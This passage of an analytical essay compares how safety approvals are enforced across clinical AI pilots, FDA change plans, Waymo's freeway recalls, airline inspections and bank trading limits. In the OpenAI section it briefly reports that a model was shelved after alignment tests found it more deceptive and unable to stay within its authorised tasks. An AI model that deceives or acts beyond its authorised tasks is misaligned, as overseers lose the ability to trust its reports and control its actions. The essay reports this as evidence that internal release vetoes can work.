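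Inaccurate alerts, like those in the Michigan study, can still be useful if staff respond to them well. In a randomised trial in a Cleveland emergency department, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues found that patients received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner when staff saw the model's alerts. Hospitals therefore needed to test both the model's accuracy and its effect on care, because a good result on one did not guarantee a good result on the other.

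Sepsis is far more common than deaths on the road, so a hospital could have tested the model's accuracy in a month rather than years. At Michigan's rate, a hospital with 3,000 stays a month would see about 200 cases of sepsis in that time. If it had run the model silently for that month, it would have found that the model caught roughly 27 to 40% of them. With a pass mark of, say, 60%, it would have kept the alerts switched off.

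### Planned changes under FDA rules

A tool can also change after it has passed its tests. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warned of "scope creep" in the Utah pilot. Once an organisation has adopted an AI system, the company behind it may be able to make large changes with much less scrutiny than at the start.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new review before a manufacturer changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since a 2022 change in the law, the manufacturer can instead ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new review each time.

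The FDA completed its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The agency asks for three parts. First, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make. Second, it sets out how it will collect data, retrain and test the software, and release the update, including the results each change must achieve. Third, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will control those risks.

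Suppose a company sells software that looks for skin cancer in photographs and wants it to support a new camera. Its plan might require the retrained software to find at least 90% of cancers in a set of 500 new images. If the software finds 88%, the company should record the failure and leave the old version in place. It can't decide that 88% is close enough, because the FDA approved the 90% threshold before anyone had seen the result.

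As in an airline's reliability programme, the weak point is that the company usually runs the test and judges the result itself. A plan generally has to keep the device within its intended use, so a company that wanted to turn a tool for advising doctors into one that acts without them would very probably need a new review.

None of this helps in Utah unless Doctronic's AI counts as a medical device. The company considers it part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not tell the Associated Press whether it had sought the FDA's permission. In January, the FDA declined to comment and said the matter was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. But Utah could use the same method without waiting for the FDA. Before Doctronic tunes its AI to escalate fewer cases, the office could require the company to run the new version on past requests, and could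 limit how many appropriate escalations the new version may miss.

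## Who can refuse: permits, independent inspectors and company vetoes

The Utah office that could demand such a test also exists to let companies try out AI, so it has some reason to want the pilots to succeed. A popular answer to this kind of conflict is that a gate binds only if someone outside the project holds it. The argument goes like this:

1. People who work on a project gain when it passes a gate.
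2. An outsider doesn't.
3. The outsider has the evidence and the power to refuse.
4. So a gate binds only if an outsider holds it.

At most, the premises show that an outsider can enforce a gate. To show that only outsiders can, they would also have to establish that people who gain from passing never refuse, and one refusal by insiders against their own interest would disprove that. Outsiders may still enforce gates more reliably, but testing this requires comparing insiders and outsiders on similar problems. Waymo's freeway problems in 2026 allow an unusually close comparison, because first the company and then a state regulator stopped its cars over the same kind of fault.

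### How California's permits work

California's route from a safety driver to commercial service has three stages, as Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, explains. The detailed rules for deployment are in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*. For ordinary cars, the steps are roughly these:

| Step | What the company needs | Who decides |
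|---|---|---|
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 test miles with a safety driver | DMV |
| Deployment | 50,000 driverless test miles, a safety case, and data on collisions, sudden braking and stranded cars | DMV |
| A new type of road, area or vehicle model | 25,000 more test miles and an updated safety case | DMV |
| Paid rides | A passenger safety plan | Public Utilities Commission |

The required miles are a quota, like the patient counts in Utah. Even 50,000 miles without a crash would only put the upper bound on the crash rate at one per 17,000 miles, about 30 times the rate of reported crashes among human drivers. The DMV's judgment of whether the cars pose "an unreasonable risk" matters more. The rules set no numerical threshold for this, so the DMV has a lot of discretion to refuse a permit and about as much to become more lenient without anyone noticing.

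A permit for city streets doesn't cover freeways, because a new type of road needs its own approval. New driving software is not on the list of changes that need approval. This is partly sensible, because the DMV has 30 business days just to decide whether an application is complete, and waiting that long before each update would leave known faults on the road. But the software a company runs under its permit may end up very different from the software it tested.

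The DMV can also return a company to tighter limits, for example by closing certain roads to its cars or requiring a test driver in each one. It normally gives 30 days' notice, but it can act immediately against an "imminent hazard". The company can then get a hearing within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force meanwhile, and the DMV's director or a DMV employee hears the case. The DMV charges the same $3,275 to process an application whether it approves or refuses, so it doesn't lose a fee by refusing.

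### Waymo stops its own cars

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, limited freeway rides to employees and their guests for more than a year. It opened these rides to the public in November 2025, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*.

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a freeway construction zone, and five more such incidents followed on 19 April. Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until staff had improved how the cars responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane and into active construction. The software had either prioritised avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again.

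According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filled in itself, the company's Safety Board decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 cars. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and started to resume freeway driving on 25 June, the same report shows. Public rides returned in late July, first in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

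Waymo told Quartz (2026) that it had restricted its freeway driving voluntarily, and the recall report doesn't mention a regulator's permission for the return to freeways. The DMV later referred to "prior restrictions" after the May incidents but didn't say who had imposed them. If Waymo's account is right, this is the kind of refusal that the outsider argument rules out, because people who stood to gain from freeway rides stopped them within a day, six months after the launch.

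However, Waymo's committee knew that the DMV could suspend the company's permits and that federal law requires companies to report safety defects. An insider may refuse mainly because an outsider would otherwise do so more harshly. We can't tell from one company's history what the committee would have done without that threat.

### The DMV closes the freeways

The second stop came from outside the company. Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars had at least eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes (Wilkins 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November.

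The DMV cited three cars that had entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates this to 5 November, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places it in the previous week, so these were probably the three cars from 9 November. The date matters because Waymo had already released its update by the 9th. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

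On 11 November, the DMV declared Waymo's driverless freeway driving an imminent hazard and barred it immediately. The order covers the company's deployment and driverless testing permits (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). It became public on 17 November. Waymo then announced a pause in all five areas where it had offered freeway rides (listed in Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026), although the DMV has no authority outside California.

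The restriction will stay until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem. According to Potter, this means proving that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no timeline, which protects the decision from schedule pressure. It also hasn't published a threshold for "reliably", so outsiders won't be able to tell whether a later approval was strict.

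Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerned cars that responded badly to officers directing traffic, and Waymo had finished that fix on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes and still had no fix on 30 November, when *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that the cars remained off freeways. Each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

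California's rules let the DMV immediately suspend any vehicle that is under an open federal recall of its automated driving system. The DMV could therefore have taken every Waymo car in the state off the road, but by the end of November it had restricted only freeway driving. The rule also gives companies a reason to delay a recall until they have a fix ready.

### Was the summer return premature?

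Waymo resumed freeway driving nine days after it began installing the new software. Even after nine days of freeway driving without a car entering a closed lane, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound at one incident every three days. That would not have ruled out the rate in October and early November, when Waymo's cars had about one every five days. To show a rate below one a month, Waymo would have needed about 90 days without an incident. Engineers can learn faster by simulating the May closures or by driving past many real ones with a specialist at the wheel, and Waymo may have done both.

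Waymo also seems to have skipped a cautious middle stage, in which it could have reopened the freeways but kept passengers away from scheduled closures for a few months while specialists tested the fix there. In a July statement quoted by Gizmodo, it announced that freeway service would resume "including areas with construction".

The committee may not be to blame, for two reasons. First, Waymo's November filing includes only incidents from 1 October onward. If the cars had none between late June and the end of September, the fix worked for three months, and most reasonable trials would have passed it. Second, the November recall also covers a newer generation of Waymo's driving system. The first recall covered only the older generation because no other Waymo car could yet drive on freeways by itself, so some of the later incidents may involve cars that the summer's evidence did not cover.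 Waymo hasn't published its freeway mileage, so outsiders can't tell whether the rate of incidents rose or fell.

On the public evidence, the return still looks premature, because Waymo reopened the riskiest part of the service after a short test. Something similar may have happened with school buses. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is investigating whether a late-2025 Waymo update failed to stop its cars from passing buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo said the fix was in place. In both cases, Waymo judged its own fix. Its insiders stopped the cars quickly in May, but their decision about when to restart was much less convincing.

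### 82% fewer injury crashes

According to Fortune, Waymo found that its driverless cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles up to June 2026. Waymo did the analysis itself, but over that many miles, the difference is too large to be luck. A regulator that keeps such cars off the road may cause injuries, because some passengers will travel with human drivers instead.

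If the ban moved a million freeway miles a month from Waymo to human drivers, those drivers would injure 0.77 people a month at the national average of 77 injuries per 100 million miles. If the 82% reduction applied to freeways, Waymo would have prevented about 0.63 of those injuries. That estimate is probably too high, because freeway driving is safer per mile than city driving.

Waymo's cars had 11 incidents in closed lanes in the 40 days up to 9 November, or about eight a month. On these assumptions, the ban prevents more injuries than it causes if more than about one incident in 13 would injure somebody. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 incidents, but that is too small a sample to show that the injury rate is below one in 13. At that rate, there would still be a 41% chance of no injuries in 11 incidents. Hitting a road worker at freeway speed is also likely to do far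 more harm than an average crash.

The 82% figure is also weak evidence about freeways. Public freeway rides had run for only about six months of the period Waymo analysed, and encounters with construction crews in closed lanes are too rare to noticeably affect an average over 270 million miles. The DMV stopped only freeway driving, where a known fault kept recurring, and let Waymo continue its city service, where its record is strongest. It could perhaps have set a narrower restriction, for example by allowing freeway driving only at hours with few closures.

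### Tesla's certificate for the Cybercab

The United States mostly lets carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The company can then sell or use the vehicle, and NHTSA may check the claim afterwards. Tesla self-certified the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors.

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the audit will examine the process and technical data Tesla used to certify the car, including how far the certification depended on treating some standards as inapplicable. ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles with no brakes* (2026) reports that Tesla was deploying about 1,000 cars, but NHTSA's file gives that figure as the estimated number of vehicles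 under investigation.

Which standards apply to a vehicle determines who can refuse its deployment. When a standard doesn't fit a design, such as a brake pedal standard for a car without one, the company can ask NHTSA for an exemption, which leaves the decision to the regulator, or it can conclude by itself that the standard doesn't apply. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also certified its own vehicles. ABC News reports that NHTSA began reviewing that certification in 2022 and closed the case in 2025 by granting an exemption, so the regulator took about three years to decide. If the Cybercab audit took that long, Tesla could expand to many cities before NHTSA reached a conclusion.

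Self-certification works fairly well when someone else can repeat the test. If a company claims that its car stops within a given distance, NHTSA can buy one and test it. Self-certification works less well for legal judgements about which rules apply, because these depend on argument as well as measurement. A clean audit also would not show whether the Cybercab drives well, since the audit concerns its certificate.

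California's permit process still relies partly on companies to judge their own cars. A company that adds a new model has to apply to the DMV, but the DMV accepts the company's own certification that a car without manual controls meets federal standards.

### Inspectors inside the airline

A gate holder can be independent of a job while working for the same company. US airlines must separate maintenance work from its inspection for Required Inspection Items, the tasks that could endanger an aircraft if done badly. Under section 121.371 of the federal aviation rules (14 CFR), nobody may inspect their own work on these items, and inspectors must be under the control of an inspection unit while they inspect. Section 121.369 requires the airline's manual to include procedures that stop others from overruling an inspector's decision.

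Suppose an inspector rejects a repair at 5 a.m. on an aircraft due to leave at 6. The manager responsible for getting it out on time can't overrule the inspector. Only the inspector's superiors in the inspection unit, or an executive responsible for both inspection and maintenance, can do that. The airline can still put its schedule first, but somebody senior has to make that decision and answer for it.

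The inspectors' main advantage over a regulator is that they can look at the part itself. The DMV has to work largely from reports, and the FAA learned about Alaska Airlines' new grease from a monthly batch of paperwork. The inspectors' disadvantage is that the airline pays them and they work every day with the people whose work they check.

In 2003, an Air Midwest commuter aircraft crashed on take-off in Charlotte, North Carolina, killing all 21 people on board. The NTSB found that a mechanic had wrongly adjusted the controls in the tail and skipped steps that should have exposed the mistake. The inspector who approved the work had also been training the mechanic on that job. An inspector who has just explained a task is less likely to notice that the explanation was incomplete. The rule against inspecting one's own work did not clearly apply, because the inspector had not done the work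 personally. The NTSB asked the FAA to bar inspectors from approving work on which they had trained the mechanic.

A company can also get around a rejection without overruling anyone, by repeating the measurement until the result passes. Alaska Airlines put a worn jackscrew back into service after a second, more favourable reading. A rule that protects decisions therefore needs to cover repeated measurements, for example by requiring the airline to keep every reading and act on the worst.

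These cases show how the separation can fail but not how often it does, because nobody investigates the thousands of inspections that went well. An airline could learn more by planting known faults in workshop parts and counting how many of those parts its inspectors reject, both on quiet days and when an aircraft is late.

### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI provides another apparent counterexample to the claim that only outsiders refuse. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised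 tasks.

If the reports are right, OpenAI stopped a release even though it had a finished model and a release date, which is evidence that a company won't always find a way to pass its own tests. Waymo's decision in May fits with this. A company that releases something dangerous can lose customers, face lawsuits or attract new laws, so its staff don't always gain when a system passes.

The reports don't give the pass mark or how far the model fell below it, so outsiders can't tell whether the decision was close. They also don't establish whether Jain could have stopped the release if OpenAI's chief executive had wanted it. At Cruise, the safety and engineering teams asked about grounding the cars, and two executives refused.

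How much the refusal set OpenAI back is also unclear. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If that model was already close to ready in September, shelving its predecessor delayed OpenAI by a few weeks and was not a very hard test of the gate. Refusing would have been much harder if the next model had been a year away and a rival had just released a better one.

A company has more reason to disclose that it held back an unsafe model than that it released one that had narrowly failed. Public refusals therefore can't show how often a company's own veto works. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish its standards before each round of tests and, afterwards, the results for every model it released or shelved.

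### Outsiders with interests of their own

Outsiders sometimes do gain when a system passes. Until October 1996, US law required the FAA to promote aviation as well as keep it safe. Congress removed the promotional duty after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing 110 people. The FAA had accepted Alaska Airlines' last two interval extensions in April and July 1996, while it still had both duties.

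But the dual role is probably not the only reason for those approvals. Three years after Congress changed the law, the FAA's Seattle office was still short of inspectors. Even without a conflict of interest, a regulator with too few inspectors can approve nearly as much as one that wants the industry to grow.

An outsider can also be biased towards refusal. If the DMV reopens the freeways to Waymo and one of its cars kills a road worker, everyone will know who approved it, but nobody will be able to identify the passengers hurt in human-driven cars because the freeways stayed closed for an unnecessary year. A gate under such a regulator would bind, but it might keep out systems that are safer than people. This is another reason to publish a pass mark, which would require the regulator to approve systems that meet it as well as allow it to refuse those that don't.

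A second regulator can catch what the first misses, as long as each does its own checking. In California, Waymo needs approval from both the DMV and the Public Utilities Commission. In November 2025 the DMV widened the area where Waymo could drive, but the company still needed the commission's approval to start service in San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an updated passenger safety plan for a wider area and a new vehicle that the DMV had already approved. This division of labour makes sense, but a mistake by the DMV about how the cars drive could easily pass through both gates.

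Getting evidence to the outsider is the hardest condition to meet. After Cruise's collision, the DMV waited 11 days for the full video. In the Waymo case, it could act within days because the cars broke the rules in front of road crews and highway patrol officers, and a video of the car on Interstate 280 spread widely. The DMV would have found it much harder to act on a fault that only Waymo's own logs could reveal, such as software that often noticed pedestrians slightly too late.

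To get the restriction lifted, however, Waymo has to submit data showing that it has fixed the problem, and it chooses which tests to include. The DMV could rely less on that choice because the state's road agency plans the closures on California's freeways. Waymo is already testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The DMV could pick several hundred closures without telling Waymo in advance, have the test cars drive past them, and ask the road crews to report every car that tried to enter.

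## Rules that are hard to set aside: automatic limits, personal certification and publication

A gate holder with full power to refuse may still be too late to use it. In the warehouse, the head of operations bypassed the gate by switching the robot to unsupervised mode before anyone had looked at its record. The company could make this harder by locking the mode until the safety manager enters an approval. The lock wouldn't improve the safety manager's judgement, but it would make that judgement much harder to ignore. The head of operations could still get around it, but only with a programmer's help and by leaving a trail.

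### Hard limits and warnings

A hard limit stops an action, and the person taking the action can't override it. A warning, or soft block, only delays it until that person clicks to continue. Suppose a trader gets 1,000 warnings a year, each takes two minutes to read, and one points to a serious mistake. Dismissing them all unread saves 33 hours and is the right decision 999 times. A trader in a hurry will soon learn to do this, and a few years without trouble will make it feel safe. A hard limit works the same way however rushed or confident the trader is, so it counters both schedule and confidence pressure.

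In the United States, the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) makes hard limits compulsory for brokers that trade directly on an exchange. Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders under the broker's identity with no checks. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) ended this by requiring automatic checks that block orders before they reach the market if they exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like mistakes. With narrow exceptions, only the broker may control these checks, and it can't rely on software that the customer built, because the SEC did not want customers to "police themselves".

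The SEC illustrated the need to act quickly with the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20 a share. If staff take two minutes to notice, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The EU regulation on algorithmic trading (RTS 6) sets similar limits on the price, value and size of orders, and on the number of messages a firm sends. Besides testing before release, firms must run stress tests every year at twice the highest volume of the previous six months. Each firm must also have a kill switch that immediately cancels all its outstanding orders, and must know which algorithm and trader each order came from.

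One RTS 6 limit closely resembles a rule for reversal. After a strategy has run a set number of times, the system switches off automatically and stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces what happened to it:

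| What happened | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits blocked part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trader dismissed the warnings on the rest | 291 | $196 billion |
| The trading system rejected some orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| The algorithm began to sell | 284 | $189 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended orders during the selling | 242 | $163 billion |
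| Orders kept running until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Hard limits stopped $248 billion even though the trader had not noticed the mistake, while the warnings stopped nothing. The published figures do not add up exactly, but the difference between the two kinds of control is clear.

A single box held 711 messages but showed only 18 at a time, and it let the trader override every soft warning with one click. The trader did this without scrolling down. This is partly understandable, because a price feed had failed and the field the trader used to check the basket's value showed minus 58,000,000, close to the expected number. The warning about the basket's total size showed only that the size could not be found. A last box did show the remaining total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended sale, and the trader clicked "OK".

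Traders at the firm were used to such boxes. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, describes an earlier error on the same desk. In November 2020, a trader closed a warning that turned out to matter and explained that it appeared frequently. That year, Citigroup's internal auditors also found that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides were appropriate.

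In about 14 minutes, the algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times what the trader had meant to sell all day. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators later fined it a total of £61.6 million. The loss could have been far larger if the algorithm had not been designed to spread its sales over the day.

The incident also shows that a kill switch is weak when it depends on people. One team did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders, and another sent an email 20 minutes after the selling had stopped. The trader noticed something wrong at 9:07 and needed several attempts to cancel the basket, which took about three and a half minutes. At the average rate of selling, roughly another $350 million in sales went through during that time.

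#### The limit that was missing

London had a hard limit of $2 billion on each share in a basket, but the average order in the mistaken basket was about $1.3 billion. Citigroup cut the limit to $250 million three days later. The new limit would still allow $87 billion across 349 shares, so the firm also needed a limit on the basket as a whole.

Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since May 2013, and by the time of the error it was set at $4 billion. That was less than a hundredth of the mistaken sale but nearly 70 times the intended one, so it would hardly have hindered the trader. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have prevented the incident, and Citigroup added one in London 11 days after the error.

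The two desks are unusually comparable because they belonged to the same bank and did similar work. Only New York was subject to the Market Access Rule, but that doesn't show the rule led to the limit, which the bank introduced almost two years after brokers had to start complying. The comparison is therefore better evidence for hard limits than for the law that requires them.

### How hard limits fail

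An automatic limit is ineffective if the people who choose it set it too high. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), Merrill Lynch allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. Its mistaken orders disrupted markets at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014, and two stocks briefly lost 99% of their price.

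The Market Access Rule was in force throughout, but it requires "appropriate" limits and lets each firm choose the numbers. Some of Merrill Lynch's limits were as high as 25 million shares, and the firm cut these to 50,000 after the SEC began to investigate. If it could trade with limits 500 times lower, it probably had no good business reason for the old ones. A firm can avoid this by basing its limits on the largest mistake it could tolerate, rather than setting them so high that no trader will complain.

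A hard limit also has to be difficult to change. The PRA found that traders changed the maximum size in a Citigroup system that quoted prices to clients about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. Only 31 of the changes were increases, but a limit that traders can change 70 times a month by themselves restricts them little more than a warning would.

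Limits can also stop working without anyone noticing. In January 2021, Citigroup switched off a duplicate check in its order router, and a software bug disabled the control against repeated orders as well. Four months later, the router began sending about 600 orders a second for one stock and produced more than a million before staff stopped it. The firm's monitors showed nothing because the disabled controls could not raise alarms. Knight Capital failed while the Market Access Rule was in force. It had a $2 million limit on the account where its unwanted shares piled up, but the SEC found that Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders.

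A firm can find most of these faults by regularly sending an absurd order through a test copy of its whole system to see what stops it. Citigroup tested its systems one at a time, and the PRA criticised it for not testing how a trade flowed through all of them. Entering a $444 billion basket as a test in London would have exposed the missing limit.

### Trading halts

An exchange can impose a hard limit on all traders at once by halting trading. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. Separate rules pause trading in a single stock that moves too far too fast. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

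A halt gives people time to find out what is wrong, which they don't have when an algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second. It works even if the firm at fault doesn't know it is responsible. RTS 6 also requires an alert to the firm within five seconds when one of its algorithms triggers a halt.

But a halt begins only after prices have moved, whether the cause is a mistake or bad news. The 4% fall during Citigroup's error would have been too small to trigger an American market-wide halt. Halts therefore protect the market from the worst cases, but they are a poor substitute for a limit inside the firm.

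### Making one person answer for the gate

Maintaining limits costs money. A manager who neglects them saves that money now, while someone else may bear the consequences of an accident later. Personal certification counters this pressure by making a named executive accountable for the controls.

Under the Market Access Rule, a broker's chief executive has to certify every year that the firm's controls comply and that the firm has reviewed them. Some firms asked the SEC to let a chief risk officer, a compliance officer or an outside firm sign instead. The SEC refused because it wanted the most senior managers to be responsible and hoped the certificate would make business and compliance staff talk to each other. The choice makes sense, since a compliance officer can report a missing control but often can't pay for it.

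Knight's certificate shows that an executive's signature may give little assurance. In March 2012, about five months before the firm collapsed, its chief executive signed a statement that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. The statement should have said that the controls complied, but he did not notice the drafting error. The supporting report contained a similar error and statements from eight senior employees. The SEC found that all of them believed Knight was complying.

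The nine people who signed were therefore sincere but wrong. The SEC noted that in its first assessment, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked. Such a list can't reveal a missing control. Merrill Lynch also broke the certification requirement in 2013 and 2014, while its limits were letting mistaken orders through.

Critics object that signing becomes routine, and these cases support that objection. Each year without an accident makes the next signature easier. One commenter warned the SEC that separate certificates for different rules could be unwieldy. The SEC let firms combine them into one document, which saves time but probably makes each statement easier to skim.

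A better certificate would include the result of a test that the firm could have failed. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the industry body that oversees American brokers, moves in this direction by asking firms how they use tests of their controls to support the certificate. For example, the chief executive could certify that the firm sent 300 oversized orders through its test system and that the limits blocked all 300. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate for such orders would be 1%. The chief executive would also find it very hard to sign this certificate if nobody had run the test.

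#### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

Britain relies on a continuing duty instead of an annual certificate. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had escaped blame by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Since 2016, senior managers at banks have needed a regulator's approval and a written statement of what each is responsible for, so the regulator can identify who was responsible for a control that fails. They must also take reasonable steps to carry out those responsibilities.

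The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) reports that about 95% of the firms it surveyed saw a positive effect on individual behaviour, as did 94% of senior managers. The PRA could not determine whether the regime had changed how firms cut executives' pay after failures.

Firms in the survey were telling their own regulator whether its rules worked, which is a more serious problem than the sample size. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the survey covered 120 firms, less than 10% of those regulated, but a random sample of 120 would put the true share between roughly 90% and 98%.

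Other studies also rely on the views of people in the industry. The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* used interviews with 45 people at 15 banking firms, along with trade and regulatory bodies. Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks* describes a survey of 60 senior managers by the banks' trade association, which found more caution at senior level but less evidence of change among other staff. This matters for gates because most of the people who dismiss warnings and change limits are not senior managers.

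In interviews described by the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2024), some people reported more conscientious decisions and clearer records, while others described managers who called in lawyers and avoided risk to protect themselves. A manager who fears blame might refuse a safe system, or might approve a dangerous one once the file contains enough signatures.

Regulators have rarely punished individuals under the regime, but *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025) finds that a lack of enforcement seems to matter little except as a signal. That signal could be important, because the regime works partly by making managers expect consequences.

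None of these studies measures whether a control held when someone wanted to get past it. Britain extended the regime to most other financial firms only in December 2019, so researchers could compare trading errors and unauthorised limit changes at those firms with those at banks, before and after that date. The results would also be useful to the government. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025) proposes to reduce the regime's burden without undermining its overall effect, but opinion surveys can't show which parts produce that effect.

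Citigroup's London broker was under the regime when its trader made the mistake. The PRA had criticised the firm's controls every year since 2018, and in November 2020 it specifically mentioned pre-trade checks. Citigroup responded with plans, including one with 59 separate actions, and fixed most of the problems its own auditors and compliance staff had found. But it could keep trading while it worked through the plans, so the PRA's letters were more like warnings than hard limits.

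### Publishing the criteria

Publishing a pass mark is most useful against schedule pressure, because a mark in an internal document is easy to lower quietly the week before a launch. Once the company has published it, anyone can compare the old number with the new one, and the people who want to proceed have to explain the change. Without publication, a worried engineer has to prove that the standard was lowered, possibly to the manager who lowered it.

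The company should also report each change of stage, as Utah's guidance for AI pilots recommends, and publish what counts as an incident. It should keep the test cases secret so that engineers can't tune the system to pass them without making it safer in general.

The evidence that publication works is much thinner than the evidence for hard limits. The SEC's Market Access Rule is a modest example. The SEC published a draft in January 2010 and received 47 comment letters before adopting the rule that November, so critics could argue about the standard before anyone knew which firms would fail it. But the SEC made only narrow changes, and the comment process doesn't show that publication later made firms comply. At Merrill Lynch, the rule was public but the limits were not, so outsiders could not see that one of the firm's limits was more than 60 times a stock's daily trading.

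### Approvals that expire

Setting an expiry date for a looser limit helps prevent drift and standing exceptions. The stricter limit returns on that date unless someone renews the looser one, whereas a looser limit that lasts until someone reviews it stays in place if everyone forgets the review. The people who want more freedom therefore have to remember the date and make their case again.

Citigroup's error shows what can happen when a loosened limit doesn't expire. One of its controls suspended orders in a share once the price had moved 5% since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing wildly, staff raised the threshold to 15%. According to the FCA, nobody reviewed the change until after the error of May 2022, 26 months later. The control suspended only eight of the mistaken orders. It would have suspended more at 5%, though the FCA doesn't estimate how many.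 If the change had lasted 90 days at a time, someone would have had to renew it eight times to keep it in force until the error.

FINRA asks brokers whether they use automated controls to restore credit limits after temporary changes. Regulators sometimes put an end date on their own approvals too. When the SEC approved the New York Stock Exchange programme that Knight was preparing to join, it approved only a 12-month pilot, so the exchange could not treat this first approval as permanent.

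Expiry dates on approvals can fail because approvers seldom set them. The PRA can approve a senior manager for a limited time, but its evaluation found that it had done so much less than planned. Expiry dates can also fail because renewal becomes a habit, as with the warehouse manager's weekly permission for the robot to run alone. To prevent this, each renewal should require evidence gathered since the last one.

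An end date can also create schedule pressure if the whole project stops on that day. Letting only the extra independence expire is safer. If a clinical AI's approval lapsed, a doctor would go back to checking each prescription renewal, and patients would still get their medicine.

### Do strict rules prevent learning?

The strongest objection to strict rules is that the people who write them can't foresee everything. Citigroup's change in March 2020 was probably sensible at the time. Prices were moving so much that a 5% control would have suspended many good orders, and staff might have looked for ways around it. Citigroup's mistake was to leave the new number in place after prices had settled.

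A written procedure for amendment answers much of this objection. RTS 6 lets a firm submit an order that its limits have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the exception, and a designated person must authorise it. The European Commission also requires firms to record who made each material change to their trading software, who approved it and when.

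This procedure does well on three of the four questions in the test for justified relaxation. The firm has the rule in place before it needs an exception, someone other than the trader checks the exception, and the exception ends after the trade. The procedure is weaker on evidence because it doesn't specify what the risk managers should look for.

For a longer change, the firm would have to fill that gap. In March 2020, Citigroup could have raised the control to 15% for 30 days and recorded every order that a 5% limit would have stopped. If 200 of those orders were sound and two were mistakes, the firm would have known roughly how many sound orders the stricter limit stopped for each mistake it caught. It could then have tried 8% or 10%. This would have taught the firm more than leaving the control at 15% for two years did, so a strict rule with a good procedure for changing it can help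 people learn.

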